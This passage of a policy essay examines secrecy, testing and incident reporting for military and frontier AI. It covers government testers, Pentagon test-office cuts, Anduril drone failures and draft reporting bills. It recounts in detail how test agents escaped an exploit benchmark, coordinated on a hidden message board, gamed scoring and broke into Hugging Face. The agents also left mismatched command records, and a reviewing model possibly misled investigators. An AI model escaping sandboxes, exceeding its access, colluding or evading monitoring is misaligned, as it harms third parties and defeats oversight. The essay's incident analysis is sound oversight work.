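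But they still depend on the government. Liu would have the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, choose the assessors. The department can also withdraw work quickly. In 2025 the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), one of the organizations Liu named, told his staff that the department was "terminating all IDA tasks" for its weapons-testing office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Cleared assessors would be more independent if they had long contracts that the agency under review could not cancel.

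### Government testers and classified deployments

The main civilian testing body is a small center in the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the center and its British counterpart access to its systems at various stages of development. In May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. With these agreements, five developers were giving the center early access, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

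By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

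Testing a model in a classified environment differs from examining a classified AI deployment, which combines a model with databases, search tools, local instructions and the habits of its users. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo might have passed any test of the model alone. NIST said the agreements also cover "post-deployment assessment", but did not say whether this includes models on military networks. No public agreement is known to give the center the right to examine logs from a classified military program.

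The center's findings have also become harder for outsiders to obtain. Reuters found that the Commerce Department had removed details of the May agreements from its website (carried by ARY News as *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented the executive order. The center kept testing internally, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the center resume publication.

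It had not resumed by November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described an organization with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The organization's new name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said the government had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change hoped it would bring the center more influence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings.

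The order directs the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build the classified benchmark. CISA has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Developers take part voluntarily. Hickok objected that the order requires no unclassified summary and gives GAO no role. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that a nonprofit group sued for records about the framework, but the administration declined to release key documents.

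DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, shows that testers can publish results while protecting their questions. The company Scale AI released the test after developing it with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that people could use for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question had a possible harmful use.

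Scale withheld the questions because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test exactly. But developers can still learn from the results that a model can recognize a question as risky and answer it anyway, and they can check their own models for the same behavior. The NNSA might have good reason not to publish comparable results, because knowing which model gives the best nuclear answers could help someone choose one to misuse. It could still report whether newer versions were safer after Anthropic had time to respond.

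### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Defense Department's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after troops received inadequately tested weapons such as the M16 rifle. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational tests are designed to show whether a system will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications. For an AI weapon, that means testing the model, the machine and the crew together.

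The office reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so the military service buying a weapon is not the only judge of whether it works. In 1986 Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

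On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also gave officials seven days to end the office's contractor support. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) later reported that he expected to save $300 million a year.

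Published figures differ on how many posts the office had before the cuts. A letter from lawmakers, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives 126 authorized civilian positions and cites GAO's review of the cuts. But the positions in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office therefore lost two-thirds to three-quarters of its civilian posts by June, depending on the starting figure. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year.

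Outsiders then lost easy access to the office's past work. Its annual reports are sanitized summaries of tests whose full results are often classified. The office completed another, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March. By the end of July, the department had removed the reports from the office's public website. An official told Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, that they had moved to a site for authorized users with a Defense Department access card.

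After the removal, the old files were still available on 17 August to anyone who had their web addresses, according to the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that republished them. The lawmakers pointed out that federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special protection. The passage they quoted does not mention a public website, but they argued that Congress had always intended the public to have the reports.

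### The Anduril test failures

In November 2025 journalists reported a series of failures by drones and other systems from Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal published *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* on 27 November, and Reuters published its own investigation the next day. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* described an incident that May in which more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. It also described two crashes of Altius drones during Air Force tests in November.

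One of the Altius drones fell from 2.4 kilometers and the other spiraled into the ground. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* also described a Ghost X drone helicopter that fell out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Ukrainian personnel had complained that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) also records a fire caused by an anti-drone system.

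Anduril's spokeswoman, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She said the company pushes its systems to their limits to improve them, and that test failures are "a natural – and intentional – part of that process". She said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but gave no details of the results.

Prior's general point is sound, because a developer that never sees a failure in testing is probably making the tests too easy. The public evidence does not show whether that point applies to these cases. Readers would need to know how many comparable tests Anduril ran, how many failed, what caused each failure and whether the fault returned after a fix. Two crashes in 20 flights would be alarming if the drones were nearly ready for troops, but two in 500 early trials might be unremarkable.

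It is also unclear how many of these were AI failures. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the drones as AI systems because they fly, watch and strike autonomously, and it counts their crashes as AI malfunctions. But an autonomous drone can crash because a part breaks, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation on a drone with no AI. Of these incidents, the idle boats come closest to a software failure that another developer could check for.

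State secrecy left a similar gap in the evidence from Ukraine. DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025) reported that Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on Altius, citing state secrets. Britain's defense ministry said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with the drones, but the ministry had an interest in their reputation because it had announced a £30 million contract to supply more of them. An independent test office could help settle such disputes by publishing the number of trials and the main causes of failure, without revealing the frequencies or maneuvers that an enemy could use to defeat a drone.

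### The case for withholding results

The strongest argument for secret testing is that publishing the findings can be dangerous. If the NNSA published a question that drew useful weapons advice from Claude, other people could try it on Claude and similar models, including models whose developers had not fixed the problem. A report explaining how to confuse a drone's navigation would help an enemy as long as the drone stayed in service. Some tests also require secrecy because grading the answers takes classified knowledge.

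Secrecy may also encourage cooperation. A company might hesitate to give the government an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if it expected every weakness to become public within weeks. In that case, even outsiders are better off with classified testing than with no government testing, provided the company fixes what the testers find.

The argument for withdrawing the old weapons reports is weaker but has some merit. According to Responsible Statecraft, the department worries that AI could compile unclassified reports into profiles of weapons' vulnerabilities. The classification order's rule on compilations already reflects this concern, and AI makes combining facts easier. But foreign governments had years to copy these reports, and the removal protected very little because the files stayed online. Restricting access now mostly affects new readers, such as a journalist or an engineer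 studying past failures. For future reports, the department could remove specific dangerous details and keep the rest public.

### When a sanitized summary is enough

A sanitized summary is enough when readers can act on it and check whether the action worked. A developer told that certain kinds of nuclear conversations need extra monitoring can build a classifier and measure the classifier's errors on its own traffic. A military buyer told that a drone gets lost under jamming can demand a demonstration. Both need to know what kind of failure to look for, but they do not need to see the original test.

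Summaries are much less useful as evidence that a system is safe. A reader who learns that secret tests found no serious problem cannot tell whether the testers asked 20 questions or 20,000, or whether they knew where to look. For the NNSA work, Anthropic could make its claim easier to assess by publishing the exact number of prompts of each kind and the classifier's error rates on real traffic, and by stating whether it held some prompts back from development. The NNSA could disclose how many red-teaming questions it asked and which versions of Claude it tested. It could do this without revealing the questions or answers.

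Readers of a public summary of a classified test would have to trust that it matched the classified record. An evaluator with a security clearance could compare the two and publish a signed statement of any disagreement, if the agency had agreed to this before the test.

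## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as an open comparison

In August 2026 three outside researchers examined a company's internal records of an AI failure, published their own account and stated whether the company had removed anything important from that account. The failure involved no classified information. AI agents (programs in which a model works through many steps on its own) had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders know far more about this incident than about the false report on the Chinese ship, and can trace some of the corrections that followed.

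### How two companies found the same intruder

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

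Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and told the public on 16 July. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was responsible. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions, but both guesses were wrong.

OpenAI did not recognize its own agents either. According to its technical report of 26 August, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity on OpenAI's internal systems, but staff did not at first connect it with the news of the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those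 credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the board, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed on 7 July, but the leaders handling the outage did not grasp what the message board meant. No secrecy law kept these people from talking to one another, but as with the Patriot clock error, the organization had the evidence and did not convey its full meaning to the people who needed it.

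The first public account left this history out. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert two days earlier, but a reader would have concluded that the company's monitoring had worked. OpenAI described the missed signals five weeks later in its technical report, where it wrote that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead.

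### What the outside investigators could examine

Other AI researchers had been pressing for details. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted the company to share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not follow instructions, posted 13 points to investigate. OpenAI then agreed to let Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work at its offices.

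METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. The first visit was planned to last two days, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. By the end of six days on site, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and had questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

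The terms still favored OpenAI, which set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behavior. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation or whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. OpenAI had also closed off access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, so the investigators could not run it.

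OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, and it limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR had secured the right to describe the terms, and it stated on the first page that, except where the text said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers some protection, but they still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important. METR acknowledged that its investigators did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices during drafting and redaction.

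Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the break-in. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the human reviewers.

### What the two reports added

OpenAI's July statements did not mention that agents had coordinated through a message board. The company described the board at a security conference before the reports came out, and METR's report then showed that about 1,200 agents had used the main board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, even though they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside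 their task. OpenAI published examples of agents that declined to take part.

METR also gave a different account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They then began reasoning about a second check, which they expected to disqualify answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

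OpenAI's August blog post describes the same mistaken expectation but still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. Another developer who read only the July statement might remove test answers from the internet, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The reports also give different impressions of how far investigators can trust the agents' records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which the record of a command did not match what the agent had run. Both statements can be true in a narrow sense, because METR saw no agent successfully edit the stored log afterward, and the log had accurately recorded a false result. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but an investigator who relies on such logs after an accident would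 want to know about them.

One of OpenAI's findings is easier for other developers to use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. METR noted that the test's creators believed many of the unsolved tasks could not be solved in the intended way, though some may just be hard. Another company can check its own tests for impossible tasks, and give agents a way to stop and report one, without seeing OpenAI's logs.

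### Changes that cite the incident and changes that only followed it

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in and changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on any day. Commercial AI models had refused to analyze the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers. It advised other defenders to have one ready, advice that did not depend on who the attacker was.

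OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's software service to the company and helped it test the patches. The patches could reach other organizations that run the same software, even if they had not heard of the break-in.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives by 25 July. It then required automated monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the decision of 27 June. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability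 to catch this behavior.

The training pause is harder to attribute to the incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. But OpenAI cited both the incident and, separately, the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model as reasons for tightening its safeguards, so it might have slowed down for Astra alone.

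Security professionals elsewhere began drawing lessons before the full reports existed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for security chiefs whose organizations run AI agents, came out on 27 July. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* cited both companies' disclosures and recommended familiar measures, such as isolating systems that execute code and limiting what each credential can do. These publications show that the warning reached people who could act on it, but not how many changed their systems.

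Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. In the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the break-in, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents. A subpoena can cover questions that OpenAI excluded from METR's review.

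In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Axios reported the sequence of disclosures but did not say that one caused the others. A connection is plausible, because OpenAI's announcement would have given any developer a reason to search its old logs. But METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so some disclosures might have come anyway.

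| Change | Connection with the break-in |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's repairs and faster alerts | Direct response |
| OpenAI's shutdown of the main model | Direct response |
| OpenAI's monitoring and 30-minute rule | OpenAI cites the incident |
| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI cites the incident and Astra's capabilities |
| Advice from the Cloud Security Alliance and SANS | Cites the incident |
| Alabama's subpoena | Part of an investigation into the incident |
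| Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures | Followed within weeks; cause not established |

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. A stricter test is whether it was a warning sign, meaning a failure that gives people outside the program reason to change their own systems or rules. The published guidance is good evidence that the break-in met this test, and the other developers' disclosures are weaker evidence.

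### A thought experiment: the same break-in on a classified network

No known classified incident matches the Hugging Face break-in, so this comparison uses a hypothetical one. A government agency tests the same OpenAI model on a classified network. The agents escape from the test and break into a second secret program on that network, run by a different agency and contractor, and nobody leaks the incident.

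| Step in the real case | Who would know | Who could speak, and to whom | Who could order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see the message board, 27 June | The testers and the network's security staff | They could tell superiors and the contractor's cleared staff | The managers of the test |
| The break-in, 11–13 July | The second program's security staff, who might suspect a foreign spy | They could tell their own agency | That agency, for its own program |
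| The victim's disclosure, 16 July | Officials whom the second agency chose to inform | Those officials, within the access rules | Each agency that received the warning |
| The two sides match their evidence, 20 July | Possibly nobody | Someone with access to both programs | An official with authority over both |
| The reports, 26 August | Inspectors general, cleared evaluators and perhaps some members of Congress | They could brief people with access, but would need permission to publish | The agency heads, and Congress through its budget powers |

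The match on 20 July is the step most likely to fail in a classified version. The real match may not have depended on Hugging Face's public announcement, since OpenAI's staff found the credentials themselves and would have had reason to call anyway. But they needed to know whom to call and to be free to compare evidence. In the classified version, the testers might not know that the second program existed. If both were special access programs, only a few senior officials might have access to both, and they would be unlikely to read security logs. Each agency could close its own case, one as a misbehaving test and the other as an intrusion by an unknown attacker.

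Finding the cause would require another exchange between the agency and OpenAI. OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training, during which models had received rewards after getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and it could do so because it held both the records of the break-in and the training data. In the classified version, the agency would hold the records and OpenAI would hold the training data. Cleared OpenAI employees might see the agency's logs, but they would have to tell the company's training staff enough to search for the pattern without revealing the operation. A sanitized summary could do this in a few sentences, for example by stating that agents facing impossible tasks had cooperated to attack another system, but someone would have to write it and get it approved.

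Investigators would also need a lot of computing power on the secret network, and a model there that would not refuse to process attack records. If the only suitable model were the one under investigation, they would have the same problem as METR but, unlike METR, could not disclose it publicly.

The classified version has one advantage. A defense secretary who understood the danger could order every military program to stop using the model the same day, while nobody at OpenAI could give such an order to Anthropic or Meta. But the news would first have to reach someone senior enough, in a form that made the danger clear. At OpenAI, where employees needed no clearance to discuss it, that took from late May to 20 July.

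The result would be different if the agents reached a private company outside the network, because that company could publish what it saw, as Hugging Face did. But the agency might never reply, and the public would then know only as much as Hugging Face did on 16 July, when it knew the attacker was autonomous but had made two wrong guesses about the model behind it.

### Secrecy in private companies

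This comparison could make private companies look more open than they are. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. By contrast, Hugging Face learned who had attacked it within nine days of the first intrusion.

OpenAI published several statements in between. On 28 July it wrote that its models had used exposed credentials on a few other services, that it was notifying the owners, and that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. It did not mention the Medicare portal. The delay is worse if OpenAI already knew of the entry than if it found out later while reviewing old records. METR could not have reported the entry, because its investigation did not cover other incidents.

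The objection is strong because Hugging Face was unusually well placed to help others learn from the attack. It noticed the attack within days, had the expertise to analyze it, and quickly made it public, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won’t be solved by any single company working in secret". A company whose agents enter a system without anyone noticing faces much less pressure to disclose the break-in, and it may decide for itself when to do so unless the law requires a report.

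Company secrecy is still easier to break than classification. OpenAI handed over 1,300 transcripts because its managers chose to, and Alabama could demand documents when it wanted more. The Australian government could say what had happened to its portal once it was informed. In a classified program, the victim, the investigators and the developer's cleared staff would need the government's permission to tell the public, even if they all thought the model's other users should know.

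## Rules for reporting military AI incidents

OpenAI opened its logs voluntarily, but in 2026 members of Congress proposed two sets of rules that would require reports of military AI failures, mostly to officials rather than the public. In May, a House panel drafted a reporting program for the whole Department of Defense. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would require companies supplying advanced AI models to tell the department about security breaches and worrying behavior. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents at the time.

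### What the House program would cover

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the secretary of defense to run one program for reporting, tracking, analyzing and fixing AI failures, from development and testing through operations. The National Security Agency and the Defense Department's other intelligence agencies would have to take part, but the CIA would not have to.

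Under the panel's definition, a "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

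The last item makes near misses reportable. The program would also collect "covered AI vulnerabilities", which are exploitable weaknesses or systemic issues that could materially affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorized behavior. People could report a fault before it had caused any event.

Wiley Rein called these definitions "incredibly broad" and noted that the text does not define harm. A chatbot's general tendency to invent facts could count as a systemic issue. If one in a thousand of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users reported one bad answer a month, the program would receive 1,300 reports a month from that platform alone. Those reports would help the department find patterns only if it had enough staff to read them.

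An official chosen by the secretary would sort the reports by whether they needed a response from the whole department, one program or a local unit. For those needing a department-wide response, the official would have to require a written correction plan and confirm that any fixes in it were in place before the system's operational use continued. This is the strongest requirement in the proposal, and it gives the official a reason to avoid putting reports in that category. During a war, commanders would resist losing a tool that thousands of people used, and calling the fault a local problem would spare them the interruption.

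The full committee revised the text before sending it to the House. The program became section 1502 in the version reported on 15 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee expanded the list of incidents to include a system's failure to obey an operator's command to disengage. It also required the program to look for failures that arise from people and machines working together, a description that fits the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

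### Protection for people who report

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any level could report through a protected channel. The secretary would have to require "prompt reporting" of every incident and vulnerability, but the text does not specify who must make the report or how soon. An analyst, the analyst's commander and the software supplier might each assume that someone else had reported an incident.

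The department could not punish anyone for a good-faith report "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein warned that the word "alone" may protect contractors less than they hope. An official who wanted to end a contract could cite the report together with a missed deadline. The ban also applies only to retaliation by the department, so it would not stop a company from dismissing an engineer who reported a fault in its model.

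Another weakness is that the text protects people from punishment for reporting a mistake, but not for making it. An analyst who admitted sending out a chatbot's false answer could still be disciplined for sending it. People in that position often know the most about what went wrong, including what they asked the model and why they believed the reply.

Wiley Rein suggested that developers might share fewer unfinished models with the government if any weakness could lead to a report. To reduce that risk, the proposal would require the secretary to protect proprietary information. Some risk would remain because the department would receive reports about companies while deciding whether to buy from them.

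### Where the reports and lessons would go

The panel left it to the secretary to write procedures for handling classified reports. It made no exception for special access programs, so their incidents would apparently have to be reported too. But a duty to report does not by itself give the receiving official access to the program. Unless the secretary granted that access in advance, the official might get a report without its most useful part, or no report at all.

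The program would need a way to share logs, system data and information about models when investigators required them. This could help with the false report on the Chinese ship, where outsiders don't know if anyone kept the conversation with the chatbot. The text does not specify whether "sharing" includes the company that made the model. An engineer there with a security clearance might recognize the fault in an hour, while the department's staff, without the training data, could spend weeks on it.

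The official would also have discretion over most of how lessons are shared, issuing guidance and alerts "as appropriate" with no minimum content or list of recipients. The Patriot project office's alert in February 1991 did not help the crew at Dhahran because it did not say how many hours the system could run before the fault became a problem. A stronger rule would require each alert to describe the conditions in which the fault appears and what users should do about it.

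Each year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary would send the congressional defense committees the number of reports, the main trends and the corrections made. The document would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, but the secretary would not have to publish the document. The committee could have required publication, as it did elsewhere in the same bill for the unclassified part of a study of US policy in Somalia.

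The annual report would describe individual incidents only if they killed or injured a member of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force. For each one, the secretary would have to give the cause, the system involved and the corrections. An AI failure that killed foreign civilians would not trigger this requirement, nor would a near miss, though both could be counted in a total.

### What Gillibrand's bill would require of suppliers

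The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, would place the reporting duty on companies that develop or provide a "frontier" model to the department. A frontier model is a large or general-purpose model that the secretary has designated as significant for national security. The department would have to add the reporting clause to existing contracts within 90 days of enactment. The eight companies that signed agreements in May could all be covered, but only if the secretary designated their models.

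A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft of a model's weights, a foreign adversary's attempts to access its systems, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with training data or safety filters. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or concerning behavior that it had not already disclosed, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorized autonomous action. The seven days would start when the company discovered something on the department's list of examples, or anything else a reasonable person would probably consider material.

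The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, so Congress would learn of a stolen model within ten days of the company's discovery, and of dangerous behavior within 14. CNN published its story on the Chinese ship at least three months after the event.

| | House program | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Not specified | Suppliers of designated frontier models |
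| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours or seven days |
| Near misses | Covered in the panel's text | Covered if they involve a listed breach, weakness or behavior |
| What Congress receives | Annual report | Notice of each incident within seven days |
| Protection for individual reporters | Limited protection from the department | None in the reporting section |
| Duty to publish | None | None |

The bill's reporting duty covers failures outside military use as well. It applies to any model the supplier has developed, which could include one that no customer has used. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, several weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the bill had been in force and OpenAI had been a covered supplier, that behavior might have started the seven-day reporting period. OpenAI could have argued that the early signs were not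 material, which is close to what its staff concluded on 27 June.

The department would thus learn about failures in civilian laboratories. Information would flow out of the department much less reliably. The secretary could pass reports to other federal agencies, but would not have to send anything to rival developers, hospitals or banks. A clause in the bill also rules out any reading that would require disclosures inconsistent with protecting classified information.

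### Neither proposal was law by mid-November

The House passed its defense bill, including the incident program, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own bill on 12 June. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* lists a department-wide system for deploying AI agents among that bill's measures. On 14 July, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed.

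Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were already poor. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) described a year of public disagreements and frustration. Lawmakers still had to negotiate and pass a final text after the November elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* also described the negotiations as unfinished.

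There was therefore no final bill that could include either proposal. The House program had the better chance because the House had passed it. Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee in June, and negotiators could still adopt its contractor duties in a compromise. If Congress does not finish before the new one meets in January 2027, both bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, so incident reporting may gain support even if reintroduction delays the law.

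### The Chinese ship under the proposed rules

The false report on the Chinese ship fits the panel's definition of an incident because it could foreseeably have led to an armed boarding. It may also have caused actual operational harm, since the military sent up aircraft for a mission that had no basis. It is still unknown which tool the analyst used, so it is unclear whether the chatbot was outside its approved limits.

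A commander who did not want to report the incident could argue that the chatbot had behaved as chatbots are known to behave and that the analyst had made the mistake. The definition gives this argument some support because it concerns how an AI system "operates". The full committee's reference to people and machines working together supports the opposite view, but it appears among the program's purposes, not in the definition. Adding a sentence to the definition about human reliance on a false output would settle whether such incidents count.

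The supplier might never have discovered the error, because its engineers would not normally see a classified conversation. Even if it had, Gillibrand's bill might not have covered the error, because the bill covers concerning behavior only if the company has not disclosed it before, and suppliers already warn that their models invent facts. But the bill would also require the department to notify Congress of incidents it discovered itself, and would let the secretary treat any event as an incident.

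Another part of the bill, which might have helped more, would require logs and retained records for "high-consequence" uses of AI. The definition of that category mentions decision support in time-sensitive operations. If the requirement had applied to the analyst's tool, investigators would probably have been able to read the prompt and the chatbot's answer.

### The disputed Claude Code report

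WIRED reported that a contractor's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, had exposed an unclassified Pentagon system. Accenture denied the report. The allegation is still a useful test of the reporting rules, because secrecy law would not have been the main obstacle to learning from such an incident.

If a coding tool changed a setting and opened a system to outsiders, the tool caused security harm, and the event would seem to be a covered incident under the House program. If a person made the change and the tool only wrote unrelated code, the event would not seem to be covered. Investigators would need the tool's logs, the contractor's instructions and the record of who approved the change, because a news report and a company's denial are not enough to establish what happened.

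The program covers AI "within the Department of Defense", which leaves unclear whether it covers a coding tool that a contractor's programmer uses on the contractor's own computers. The department could reasonably interpret the phrase to include software work done on its behalf, but a contractor trying to limit its duties could just as reasonably object that the tool was never the department's system. Since contractors write so much military software, Congress should settle this in the text.

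Gillibrand's bill has a different gap, because its reporting duty falls on companies that develop or provide frontier models to the department. A consulting firm that only used a model to write code might not have to report, and the model's developer would have to only if it had its own covered contract. Anthropic was losing its classified work in 2026, so neither it nor the consulting firm might have had to report an event involving its coding tool.

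### Inspectors, auditors and committees

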